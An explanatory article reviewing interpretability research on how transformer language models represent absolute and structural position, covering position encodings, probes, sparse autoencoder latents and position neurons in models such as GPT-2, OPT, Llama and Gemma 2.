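# How language models represent sentence, paragraph and document position internally

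## What does it mean for a language model to know its place in a text?

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text. It receives the text as a sequence of numbers, one for each token, which is usually a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. These numbers don't show whether a token is the third in its sentence or the first in a new article. Human readers work this out from full stops, line breaks and the meaning of the words, and researchers have looked inside trained models for internal values that represent the same information. This research is part of interpretability, which tries to find out what a network's internal numbers stand for.

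Suppose that a document consists of these two paragraphs:

> The ferry left at noon. Rain had delayed it.
>
> By evening the harbour was empty. Two boats stayed behind.

If every word, full stop and paragraph break counts as one token (real models split text slightly differently), "stayed" is the third token of its sentence, the tenth of its paragraph and the twenty-second of the document.

The context is the stretch of tokens available to the model, and it need not begin where a document begins. As Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings*, a training context is usually much longer than a sentence, so developers pack many sentences into it. A sentence can therefore start almost anywhere in the context. If 300 tokens of an unrelated article come before the ferry text, "stayed" is token 322 of the context. If the context opens in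 the middle of the document, at "Rain", it is token 16. Its place in the sentence is the same in both cases. A token's absolute position is its index counted from the start of the context, and its structural position is its place relative to the edges of its sentence, paragraph or document. Many models also put a special beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token in front of the text to mark the start of the context, which is the start of a document only if someone cut the text that way.

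Experiments often use stand-ins for these boundaries. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) measured distance from the last full stop as a stand-in for the start of the sentence, from the last newline for the start of the paragraph, and from the beginning of the input for the start of the context. None of these is the distance from the start of a document.

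A model could hold place information in several forms. For the last sentence of the passage they look like this:

| | Two | boats | stayed | behind | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Distance signal | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Ordinal index (sentence within the document) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Distance still to go | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A start marker is active only at or just after a boundary. A distance signal rises or falls with the number of tokens since the boundary, though not necessarily in even steps. An ordinal index gives the number of the sentence or paragraph, as in "the fourth sentence". A model can at best estimate the distance still to go, because it depends on words that come later. Evidence for one form is weak evidence for another. A distance signal can be used to identify a start by checking whether the distance is zero, but the distance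 can't be recovered from a start marker alone. A distance signal that resets at every full stop doesn't record how many full stops have passed, so it can't supply an ordinal index.

Position in a text should matter for prediction because sentence and paragraph boundaries are tokens that the model has to predict. A full stop is unlikely three words into an English sentence, and a paragraph break is unlikely in the middle of one. Sun and colleagues use the full stop as their example of why a model would keep positional information available at every token. But grammar already provides some of the same information. After "Two boats" the sentence still lacks a verb, so a model that has learned English can rule out the full stop without counting anything. A position signal is useful only if it improves predictions beyond what grammar allows, and the size of that improvement has to be measured.

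### How token order enters a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and converts each token's final vector into probabilities for the next token. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, which is the average negative log probability the model gave to the true next token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe each token's vector as a residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The stream is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far, and what one layer adds stays there unless a later layer deletes it.

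Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The attention part consists of several heads, and a head copies information from the residual streams of some tokens to that of another:

h_i = W_O Σ_j A_ij W_V x_j

Here x_j is the residual stream at token j, W_V and W_O are learned matrices that select what the head reads and writes, and A_ij is the weight on token j when the head updates token i. The head computes these weights by comparing a "query" vector from token i with a "key" vector from token j. In a language model, a causal mask restricts j to token i and the tokens before it. Each neuron in the feed-forward part computes one number from the vector of a single token. Information about an earlier full stop can therefore reach "stayed" only through attention.

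Attention without a mask or a position mechanism ignores token order. *Position Encoding in Transformers* (Li, 2026) shows algebraically that shuffling the input tokens shuffles the outputs in the same way. Designers therefore have to add order information separately.

GPT-2, GPT-3 and OPT learn one vector for each position index and add the vector for index i to the vector of the i-th token. Sinha and colleagues gave models single sentences but numbered the tokens from, say, 101 instead of 1, which leaves every distance within the sentence unchanged. GPT-2 gave more than 70% of the test sentences their best score when the numbering was not shifted, and shifting it made most of the models much worse at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The index therefore affected how these models handled a sentence even when it carried no information about the sentence.

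Most open models since 2022 use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, introduced. RoPE adds nothing to the token vectors. Inside each attention head it splits the query and key vectors into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's index. For a query q at index m, a key k at index n and a rotation speed θ, the comparison becomes

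(R(mθ) q)ᵀ (R(nθ) k) = qᵀ R((n − m)θ) k

where R is a rotation. The two indices enter the result only through their difference. *RoVE* (2026) points out a limit of the scheme: the rotation affects where a head looks, while the content that the head then copies carries no trace of how far away it came from. Practice is less uniform than the name RoPE suggests. Of the 22 open-weight models in *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026), 13 apply RoPE in every attention layer and nine vary the encoding from layer to layer; two of those nine, Command R7B and SmolLM3, have layers with no position encoding. For GPT-4, as Li notes, OpenAI has not published the mechanism.

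A transformer can also work without an explicit position encoding. Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, trained such a model with 1.3 billion parameters. It reached a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of 13.10, against 13.05 for the same model with learned position vectors. They attribute this to the causal mask, which limits each token to attending to itself and earlier tokens. The tenth token can attend to ten tokens, so a model that can estimate that number can infer the token's position. In a comparison that supports this explanation, training a model without the mask, which reads in both directions, gave a perplexity of about 4 with the encoding and 147 without it. Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*,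 propose instead that nearby tokens end up with similar vectors, from which a model could reconstruct their order.

Large models have returned to this design in a mixed form. Kimi K3 has no explicit encoding in the layers that attend to the whole context, and alternates them with layers that favour recent tokens. Dawes, Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention*, trained hybrids of this sort, with up to about 350 million parameters, to find out where their information about order comes from. A layer that averages over the last 64 tokens gives neighbouring tokens nearly the same average, with 63 of 64 terms in common, and the overlap shrinks steadily with distance. Averaging over all tokens so far makes nearby positions harder to distinguish, because at token 1,000 the layer's output shares 99% of its terms with its output ten tokens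 earlier. The same paper cites an earlier experiment in which probes could read absolute position from models with only global attention and no encoding, but not from hybrids. Findings about absolute position in GPT-2 may therefore not apply to the newest architectures.

All these mechanisms supply a token's index or the distance between two tokens, but not a token's place in a sentence or paragraph. RoPE lets a head at "stayed" pick out the token two places back, but the rotation doesn't mark that token as the start of a sentence. The model has to learn from text that the full stop after "empty" ends a sentence while the one in "Dr. Smith" does not, and then carry that information forward to later tokens.

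### Reading activations, decomposing them and changing them

Researchers most often look for information about position with a probe, a small model trained to predict one quantity from the activations of a frozen language model. A linear probe computes ŷ = g(W h + b), where h is the activation vector at some layer, W and b are learned weights, and g turns the result into a class or a number. Haviv and colleagues trained a separate probe on each layer of their model without position encoding to predict the token's index, from 0 to 1,023. The probe after the first layer did no better than chance. Within four layers the probes could predict position, and by the middle of the network they did about as well as probes on a model with learned position vectors.

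A good score shows that the information is present in a form the probe can extract, but not that training put it there. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (2023) reports that probes can read token position from a transformer with random weights and random input vectors. The probe may also compute part of the answer itself. Haviv and colleagues used a two-layer network, and *Probing Classifiers* (2021) quotes a warning that a complex probe can infer features that the model never uses. Even a linear probe can score well by memorising words. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) recounts how earlier researchers measured this memorisation with control tasks, which give random labels to word types. In English, a probe could identify most sentence openings by detecting capital letters,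 without finding any position signal.

Low probe scores also need careful interpretation, because they depend on which part of the model is probed. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) ran more than 144,000 probes on vision and language models and found that the last layer's output, the usual choice, was often far from the best. Their probes classified whole texts and images from an average over all tokens, so the size of the effect may differ for the position of a single token.

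A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not require the researcher to choose a quantity in advance. One might hope to read a model neuron by neuron, but neurons tend to respond to unrelated things; Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. An SAE instead rewrites the activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

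f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The first line turns x into a much longer list of non-negative values, and the function σ sets most of them to zero. The second line uses the remaining values to compute x̂, an approximation of x. Each entry in the dictionary, called a latent, has an activation value (its entry in f(x)) and a direction (its column of W_dec). Training lowers the squared distance between x and x̂ while a penalty or a fixed limit keeps the number of active latents small.

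An SAE can find directions that nobody thought to look for, but someone still has to interpret them by inspecting the texts on which a latent is active, or by correlating it with a candidate such as the distance from the last full stop. This evidence is as correlational as a probe's. SAEs are also awkward for studying position because the penalty favours latents that are usually off, whereas the distance since the last full stop has a value at every token. Researchers had suspected that "dense" latents, which are active on more than 10% of tokens, were artefacts of training until Sun and colleagues found position-tracking latents among them. Another limitation is that the widely used set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, released in *Gemma Scope* by Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), was trained without the special tokens that begin and end a sequence. They add that the field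 has no agreed measure of an SAE's quality.

To find out whether a model uses a signal, one has to change the signal and watch the output. Researchers usually do this by ablation. They remove a component or a direction from the activations, for instance by fixing its value across tokens, and compare the model's predictions with and without it. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studied small models trained on strings of nested brackets. Probes could read the nesting depth, a distance and the identity of the bracket that had to close next. Removing the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, while blocking attention to the bracket that had to close next destroyed it. Conversely, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found middle-layer activations in object-counting vision models that influenced the answer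 even though a probe could barely read the count from them.

An intervention has to isolate the signal being tested. Haviv and colleagues shuffled the tokens before a randomly chosen one, saw the loss on that token rise from about 4 to about 11, and concluded that their model uses the positional information it acquires. But shuffling changes the word order before the token while leaving its index the same. The result therefore shows that the model depends on word order, but leaves open whether it uses the index. A better design removes only the direction being tested and compares the effect with that of removing other directions. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) did this for a direction that encodes whether a name has appeared before, with a random direction and a direction fitted to shuffled labels as controls. Removing the direction should have raised accuracy if it was causing the model's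 below-chance answers, but accuracy fell from 0.317 to 0.290. If removing a direction changes nothing, the model may not use the signal, or it may hold a second copy along another direction.

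## How do models represent the distance from the start of the context?

Absolute position is the easiest kind to study because it doesn't depend on the words. A researcher can line up thousands of texts by token index, average over them and keep whatever varies with the index. Most of the detailed results come from OPT and GPT-2, which have learned position vectors. Models without such vectors also represent the index, but in other ways.

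### Neurons that fire at certain positions

The usual test for a position neuron comes from Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, who studied OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT's feed-forward neurons output zero unless their input is positive, so at each token a neuron either fires or does not. Voita and colleagues ran the models on full contexts of 2,048 tokens from Wikipedia, mathematics exercises and computer code, and counted how often each neuron fired at each position. They then computed the mutual information between firing and position, which measures how much the position reveals about whether the neuron fires:

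I = (1/T) Σ_p [ f_p log(f_p / f) + (1 − f_p) log((1 − f_p) / (1 − f)) ]

Here T is 2,048, f_p is the share of texts in which the neuron fires at position p, and f is the average of f_p over all positions. A neuron that fires equally often at every position scores zero. Voita and colleagues counted a neuron as positional if it scored above 0.05. They don't give the base of the logarithm, so the score could be in nats (natural logarithm) or in bits (base 2), which would make it 1.44 times as large.

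A neuron that fires at exactly half of the positions, the same ones in every text, gets the highest possible score. In this case f is 1/2 and every position contributes log 2, so the score is 0.69 nats. The score is the same whether the neuron fires throughout the first 1,024 positions or at every second token.

For a neuron that fires only at the first four positions, again in every text, f is 4/2,048, or about 0.002. Each of the four positions contributes log 512, about 6.24, and each of the other 2,044 contributes about 0.002. The score is (4 × 6.24 + 2,044 × 0.002) / 2,048, or about 0.014 nats (0.020 bits). The neuron fails the test in either unit, although position alone determines when it fires. To pass, it would have to fire at all of the first 18 positions, or the first 12 if the cut-off is in bits. The test therefore misses neurons that fire only at the first few positions, although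 Voita and colleagues began looking for position neurons after noticing some of this kind.

The test also can't detect structural position. Sentences can begin at any index, so a neuron that fires on the first word of each sentence has almost the same f_p at every index and scores close to zero.

Voita and colleagues sorted the neurons that passed into four types. In plainer names than theirs, they are:

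| Type | How the firing rate varies along the context |
|---|---|
| Oscillatory | Alternates between ranges where the neuron fires and ranges where it does not |
| Threshold | Reaches both 0 and 1, usually switching once, at some position |
| One-sided | Stays at 0, or at 1, over some range but never reaches the other extreme |
| Other | Depends on position without staying at 0 or 1 anywhere |

The clearest oscillatory neurons behave the same way on encyclopedia articles, mathematics and code. In the second layer of OPT-125M, ten of them activate in nearly the same pattern of position ranges, each shifted slightly from the others, and all ten are needed to cover the 2,048 positions. A later layer could narrow down a token's index from which of the ten are active. That alone couldn't give the exact index, since ten on-off values have only 1,024 combinations, but the strength of each activation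 and the other position neurons could add detail.

Larger models use this kind of coding less. Oscillatory neurons are the most common type in models below 6.7 billion parameters and absent from the larger ones. Between 13 and 66 billion parameters, one-sided neurons also replace threshold neurons. Position neurons appear mostly in two groups of layers, one in the first third of the network and a weaker one after it. Voita and colleagues conclude that larger models rely less on exact absolute position, even though all the models receive it as input.

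An experiment on the same family of models makes it doubtful that large OPT models stop using the position index. Sinha and colleagues, whose renumbering of single sentences disrupted GPT-2, also renumbered the prompts for six language tasks and gave them to OPT models of up to 30 billion parameters. Accuracy usually fell, and the larger models were more sensitive to the shift. If they had stopped using the index, renumbering should have affected them less. They may instead spread it over many neurons, each of which depends on position too weakly for a test of single neurons to detect.

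Position neurons recur across training runs. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting weights. Only 1% to 5% of neurons had a close counterpart in the other models, and these included position neurons. Using the same mutual-information test, Gurnee and colleagues found various positional patterns, concentrated in the first three layers (layers 0 to 2). This slightly surprised them, because GPT-2 could have learned to put the same information directly into its position vectors.

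### Position latents at GPT-2's input

Before layer 0, GPT-2's residual stream is just a token vector plus a position vector, so one can generate every input that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) could receive there and check what each latent responds to. In an SAE with 24,576 latents trained on 128-token contexts, only about 50 latents respond mainly to position. Each is active over a short range of positions, whatever the token.

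There are fewer such latents than positions because neighbouring position vectors point in almost the same direction, and the penalty on active latents means the SAE gains little from learning a separate one for each position. The latents therefore divide the smooth curve of position vectors into pieces. The number of pieces depends partly on the size of the SAE and the strength of its penalty, so finding 50 latents does not show that GPT-2 has 50 separate position concepts.

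The SAE fails on tokens after the 128th because it was never trained on their position vectors, so it encodes them as combinations of directions it has learned. Its position latents activate as if the token were much nearer the start, and latents for particular words activate on the wrong words. For example, a latent that responds to arrows in computer code also responds to the fragment "leep" late in a context. The reconstruction is worse than a random vector of similar length would be. Position latents from an SAE are thus reliable only within the context lengths used to train it. SAEs for Pythia, a family of models with RoPE, don't appear to have this problem.

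### Separating position from content

Position also persists well beyond the input. Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, isolated it with averages alone. They write the activation of text c at position t, in any given layer, as

h_{c,t} = μ + pos_t + ctx_c + resid_{c,t}

The vector μ is the average over all texts and positions. The position part, pos_t, is the average over all texts at position t, minus μ. The context part, ctx_c, is the average over all positions in text c, minus μ, and mostly reflects the topic. The remainder includes most of what is specific to one token.

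In GPT-2, the position parts trace a smooth, often spiral curve through the layers. The curve occupies about 11 of the 768 dimensions and consists almost entirely of slow waves along the context. It is nearly at right angles to the context parts, so GPT-2 can change one with little effect on the other. Song and Zhong got a similar curve from random tokens, which makes it unlikely that the curve only reflects how texts tend to begin.

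They applied the same method to models with other position encodings. BLOOM uses ALiBi, which lowers the attention score between two tokens in proportion to their distance. BERT uses learned position vectors but reads in both directions. On web text, Song and Zhong measured the following averages over layers:

| Model | Position encoding | Size of position part relative to the activations | Estimated dimensions | Cosine similarity with context part |
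|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124M | Learned vectors | 0.84 | 11.4 | 0.05 |
| BERT, 124M | Learned vectors | 0.78 | 12.5 | 0.05 |
| BLOOM, 560M | ALiBi | 0.30 | 10.2 | 0.16 |
| Llama 2, 7B | RoPE | 0.14 | 9.4 | 0.19 |

All four models have a low-dimensional position part, but it is several times smaller in the models without learned position vectors. The right angle is less general, since BLOOM and Llama 2 have similarities above the 0.1 or so that Song and Zhong expect from random directions. The models also differ in size and training data, so the table can't show how much of the difference is due to the encoding. Song and Zhong left out the first token, whose activations are unusual, and the last layer, where they found little of the position part.

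In GPT-2, the position part of the activations helps determine which tokens a head attends to. If each activation is split into a position part and everything else, the attention score between two tokens becomes the sum of four terms, one of which depends only on the two positions. In more than 43% of GPT-2's heads, this term is largest at the current token for over 80% of positions. Because the position parts form a smooth curve, nearby tokens also score highly, so the head attends to them too. The position term accounts for the attention pattern in one head that attends to neighbouring tokens, while the content terms account for the pattern in heads that detect repeated words.

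The method is poorly suited to detecting structural position, because sentences start at different indices in different texts and averaging at a fixed index mixes first words with last words. A signal for the distance from the last full stop would therefore end up in the remainder instead of pos_t, and Song and Zhong didn't analyse the remainder closely.

### How a model can learn the index without an encoding

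Haviv and colleagues used a probe to predict each token's index in a model that had no position encoding. The probe was most accurate near the start of the context and less precise further on. All their models, with or without an encoding, lost much of this position information in the last layers. Haviv and colleagues suggested that the model without an encoding gets the information from the causal mask, and later work has examined how the mask could supply it.

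*The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* provides a proof that a single layer is enough. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) shows that some choice of weights lets the first layer write the absolute index into the residual stream. As *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) explains, one way to do this uses the BOS token. Suppose that a head attends equally to all tokens so far, and that it copies a 1 from the BOS token and a 0 from every other token. At token t its output is

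(1 + 0 + … + 0) / t = 1/t

The feed-forward part can then convert 1/t into other functions of t. But 1/t flattens quickly. It falls from 0.100 to 0.091 between tokens 10 and 11 and by only about one millionth between tokens 1,000 and 1,001, so a model would need great precision to distinguish late positions this way. *A Formal Framework* also points out that the construction gives a model less than learned position vectors do.

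A BOS token is convenient but not necessary. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* derives another signal, from a transformer with random weights. Attention scores in such a network are nearly equal, so each head averages over all the tokens so far, and averages over more random vectors are smaller. If d is the width of the residual stream and σ is the standard deviation of the weights, each number in the attention output at token m has variance

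d²σ⁴ / m

This too depends on 1/m, so it also flattens out at late positions. In a trained model without position encoding, the lowest layer still followed the formula closely, but higher layers departed from it.

Zuo and colleagues propose that the signal is the similarity of neighbouring tokens, which comes from the same averaging. If the token vectors are at right angles and of equal length, the average over the first m tokens and the average over the first n (with m < n) have a cosine similarity of √(m/n). For tokens ten apart, this rises from 0.71 at tokens 10 and 20 to 0.995 at tokens 1,000 and 1,010. Zuo and colleagues trained transformers of 10.6 million parameters to add, reverse, search and reorder digits, then measured how often similarity and variance each put earlier tokens in the right order, where chance is 50%. In the last layer, similarity gave the right order in 76% to 85%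 of comparisons, depending on the task, and variance in 43% to 85%. They accept that neither signal is enough to explain their models' near-perfect answers.

These results show what a causal mask makes possible, but trained models may work differently. *The Impact of Positional Encoding* compared attention patterns and found that trained models without an encoding resembled models that learn a bias for each distance between tokens. They were least like models with learned absolute vectors or RoPE. A small experiment in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) also found a limit to what the mask provides. The correct answer depended equally often on the first or the last item of a sequence. Models with an explicit encoding learned to favour both ends, but a causal model without one learned to favour only the beginning.

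Voita and colleagues trained two versions of the 125-million-parameter OPT model on the same web text, one with position vectors and one without. Both developed strongly positional neurons. The version without position vectors had threshold neurons, which separate early positions from late ones, but no oscillatory neurons.

The form of the signal would explain this difference. A neuron that receives w/t and subtracts a fixed amount b is positive only while t is less than w/b, so it switches once. Learned position vectors follow a curve made of waves, so a neuron that adds up several of their coordinates can rise and fall repeatedly and fire on each crest. The experiment was not designed to test this explanation, and training time is another possible factor. The version with position vectors had no oscillatory neurons after 50,000 or 150,000 batches but had them by 300,000, when the two versions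 were compared. The other version might have needed longer.

### Absolute position in models with RoPE

RoPE gives an attention head only the difference between two token indices, but models that use it also have a causal mask, and there were early signs that they pick up absolute position. *The Impact of Positional Encoding* found that on inputs longer than those used for training, RoPE models behaved more like models with learned absolute vectors than like models with other relative schemes.

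Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, traced where position information emerges in the model. They further trained several versions of TinyLlama, a RoPE model with 1.1 billion parameters, including one with RoPE and one with no positional encoding. The context length was 2,048 tokens. Like Song and Zhong, they averaged the activations at each position over many texts. After the first layer, only about the first four tokens had distinctive averages, and the rest were nearly alike. By the seventh layer, the averages differed along the whole context.

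This suggested that later tokens get their position from the first few. In some versions, each token can attend only to the previous 512, and the position information spread gradually, with the number of distinct position vectors growing by about 512 with every layer. Dong and colleagues then removed information from selected tokens in the versions with full attention. In the RoPE version, they removed the difference between the first four tokens' average activations and the average over all positions. The position vectors of tokens after the 256th changed almost completely, with a cosine similarity of 0.17 to the originals. The same change to tokens 4 to 256 left a similarity of 0.99. Removing the text-specific part of the first four tokens' activations also made almost no difference.

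The first tokens clearly matter, but perhaps not only because they mark position. They normally attract a large share of attention, and perplexity rose from 6 to more than 1,000 when Dong and colleagues made them look like average tokens. An intervention that destructive disrupts everything later in the network, so it can't show that the model needed the position index itself.

The most direct study of RoPE is *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2026). Ruscio and colleagues tested Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion and Mistral with 7 billion, mostly on 256-token passages from Wikipedia. For each attention head, they predicted the scores between tokens from distance alone, fitting a separate value for each distance. They then added the two tokens' absolute positions to the prediction and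 measured how much more of the variance in the scores it explained.

Averaged over heads, the extra share was only 1% to 2%, but it was 25% to 31% for the first five tokens, falling to about 3% for tokens 12 to 25 and 0.3% after token 200. The share was about the same on random tokens as on natural text. Attention in these models therefore distinguishes absolute positions mainly near the beginning of the context.

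Ruscio and colleagues attribute part of the effect to the softmax, the step that turns scores into attention weights. If the score s depends only on distance, the weight on token j at token i is

A_ij = exp(s(i − j)) / Σ_{k ≤ i} exp(s(i − k))

With RoPE, position affects the numerator of an attention weight only through the distance between the two tokens, but the denominator gains a term with every new token. If all scores are equal, the weight on the token three places back is 1/5 at token 5 and 1/100 at token 100. This is the same 1/t signal, which RoPE does not remove. One argument is that the rest of the position signal comes from activations that already vary with position when they enter the attention head.

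To separate the two sources, they removed the causal mask from the trained models. Between 9% and 35% of the effect remained, depending on the model, and they attributed this remainder to the activations. The split is less certain than these percentages imply, partly because the models had never run without a mask, so their activations may have changed in other ways. The regression, as they define it, also predicts scores before the softmax divides by the sum in its denominator. The mask can affect those scores only by changing the activations that earlier layers pass on, and activations are the other source.

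It is also unclear how widely the position information is spread. In the smallest Llama model, Ruscio and colleagues removed the single direction that best predicted a token's index, and the effect on attention scores fell by only 3%. Switching off 52 randomly chosen heads reduced it by 17%. By contrast, *Mitigate Position Bias in Large Language Models via Scaling a Single Dimension* (2024) reports that rescaling one activation coordinate (number 2,393) in Vicuna-7B, a chat model built on Llama, changed how much attention the model paid to facts at different depths in a long prompt and how well it retrieved them. Both results can be true, because one coordinate may strongly influence retrieval without holding most of the position information, and rescaling it can affect attention for reasons other than position. The paper also reports that using too large a factor, or rescaling the wrong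 coordinate, makes performance much worse.

Only some of the older results carry over to RoPE models. The position latents at GPT-2's input are parts of its learned position vectors, so a RoPE model has no equivalent at its input. Oscillatory neurons probably also depend on learned vectors, given Voita and colleagues' comparison, as does the large position component at right angles to content. The low-dimensional position component does occur in Llama 2, which uses RoPE, and the causal mask gives any RoPE model a position signal that is sharp near the start of the context and faint later on. Sun and colleagues found dense SAE latents in Gemma 2, which also uses RoPE, and some of these track the distance from the start of the context.

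## Which features track the distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph?

Besides the context-tracking latents in Gemma 2 2B, Sun and colleagues found latents whose values change with the distance from the last full stop or newline. To their knowledge, nobody had described such latents before. Nearly everything known about them comes from this one study of one model.

### The correlation test

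For each layer of Gemma 2 2B, Sun and colleagues took a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents and kept the dense ones, which are active on more than 10% of tokens. They ran the model on 5,000 stretches of text, each 1,024 tokens long. At every token they computed the projection of the residual stream vector h on the direction d_j of each dense latent j:

p_j = d_j · h

They chose the projection over the latent's activation value because a Gemma Scope latent outputs zero whenever its input falls below a learned threshold, while the projection has a value at every token. They suspected the direction carries position information on both sides of that threshold.

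They then used Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, to measure how closely each projection followed the distance from the last full stop, the last newline and the beginning of the input. Spearman's ρ is the ordinary correlation between the ranks of the values. It is 1 if the projection always rises with distance, −1 if it always falls and about 0 if there is no overall trend. A plot of ρ for all the latents showed groups of outliers, and they counted a latent as tracking a boundary if ρ was above 0.4 or below −0.4.

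Latents that track sentences or paragraphs are common before layer 10 of the model's 26 layers and rare after it. Latents that track the context occur throughout. Three latents from layer 5 serve as examples:

| Latent in layer 5 | Boundary | Behaviour in the example texts |
|---|---|---|
| 4341 | Sentence | High at the beginnings of sentences, and strongly active on topic sentences |
| 8680 | Paragraph | High at the beginnings of paragraphs, and not reset by extra line breaks |
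| 697 | Context | Changes with position in the context |

The paper's layer-by-layer chart probably undercounts paragraph latents. It puts each latent in only one class, but some latents pass more than one test, most often the sentence and paragraph tests. Sun and colleagues assigned these latents to the class whose test they trusted most, and they trusted the sentence test much more than the paragraph test.

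The model may still keep the information after layer 10, despite the drop. A later layer's SAE could spread it over many sparse latents, which the study left out, or over several dense ones that each fall short of 0.4. The dense directions also change at about this depth. Sun and colleagues compared the subspaces spanned by the densest latents in different layers and found one stable subspace in layers 0 to 4 and a different one in layers 10 to 22.

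### What a correlation of 0.4 establishes

The table illustrates how much the test can detect, using five invented signals over the eight tokens after a full stop. It gives each signal's rank correlation with distance from the start of the sentence.

| Tokens since the full stop | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves at every token | 128 | 64 | 32 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | −1.00 |
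| High early, low late | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.87 |
| Start marker | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Noisy decline | 4.1 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.40 |
| Peak in the middle | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.00 |

For the noisy decline, the ranks from lowest to highest are 8, 4, 5, 1, 6, 7, 2 and 3. They differ from the ranks of the distances (1 to 8) by 7, 2, 2, 3, 1, 1, 5 and 5. The squares of these differences add up to 118. With n tokens and no ties,

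ρ = 1 − 6 Σ(difference)² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 6 × 118 / (8 × 63) = −0.40

This signal is highest at the first token and second-highest at the sixth. It can't distinguish the third token from the fifth. A rank correlation of 0.4 means that distance accounts for 0.4², or 16%, of the variance in the signal's ranks.

A correlation of this size could easily arise by chance over eight tokens, but could not plausibly do so over the 5.12 million tokens in the Gemma test. So a latent that passes does tend to rise or fall with distance, even if distance explains only a small part of its value.

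The correlation depends only on the order of the values, so it gives little information about the shape of the signal. A signal that halves at every token and one that falls by one at every token both get a perfect score. A signal with just two levels, one for each half of the sentence, would be a poor way to count tokens, but it still scores −0.87.

A start marker also passes in the table, but the sentence there is short and the marker is exactly zero after the first token. In a 20-token sentence, the same marker scores −0.38. If its values after the first token vary at random, as a real projection's would, the expected score is only −0.14. A latent that responds only to the first token is therefore unlikely to pass in ordinary prose. But a signal that is higher for the first four of 20 tokens, and varies at random within those four and within the other 16, has an expected score of −0.48.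 Latent 4341 could therefore be a gradual count or a mark on the opening few words. A plot of its average projection at each distance from the full stop would distinguish the two.

The test also misses latents that peak in the middle of a sentence, which score zero however regular they are. GPT-2's input has latents of this kind for absolute position, each active over a short range, so similar ones may exist for sentence position. The study *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* used SAEs to look for such features in several model families, but it examined position within a line of text rather than within a sentence.

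### Why the latents are dense and come in opposed pairs

A distance signal has a value at every token, unlike most topics and words, which are absent from most texts. Sun and colleagues suggest that the model stores this signal along a consistent direction in every residual stream vector, and that the SAE learns that direction.

Dense latents usually come in pairs with opposite directions. To measure this, Sun and colleagues gave each latent i the score

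s_i = max over j ≠ i of cos(e_i, e_j) · cos(d_i, d_j)

where e is the vector with which the SAE reads a latent's value and d is the latent's direction. If two latents are opposite in both respects, both cosines are −1 and the score is 1. Two identical latents would score 1 as well, but the researchers checked and found none. Most latents that are active on more than 30% of tokens score above 0.9. The same trend appears in GPT-2 and in SAEs with a different activation function.

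The pairs arise because an ordinary SAE can't give a latent a negative value. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, works out the simplest case, in which the SAE has to represent a single number x. It can write

x ≈ b + z₁ − z₂, with z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≥ 0

where b is a constant and the SAE pays a penalty proportional to z₁ + z₂. If the reconstruction is exact, only one of the two latents needs to be active at a time, and the penalty for a token is proportional to |x − b|. The total over all tokens is lowest when b is the median of x. One latent then covers the tokens above the median and the other covers those below it. If x has its lowest value on more than half of the tokens, the median equals that value and one latent is enough. Dorrell proves that adding a third latent never helps.

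In a sentence of 20 tokens, the median distance lies between the tenth and eleventh tokens, so by this derivation a distance signal needs an "early" latent and a "late" latent, each active on half of the tokens. A start marker is zero on 19 of the 20 tokens and needs only one latent, active on 5% of them. Sun and colleagues examined only latents active on more than 10% of tokens, so they were more likely to find distance signals than start markers. The derivation describes an ideal SAE with a particular penalty, and the Gemma Scope SAEs differ in detail, but it explains why dense latents are rarely active on more than half of all tokens.

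If two latents have exactly opposite directions, their projections correlate with position equally strongly but with opposite signs. Both latents pass the test, so there can be up to twice as many position latents as position signals.

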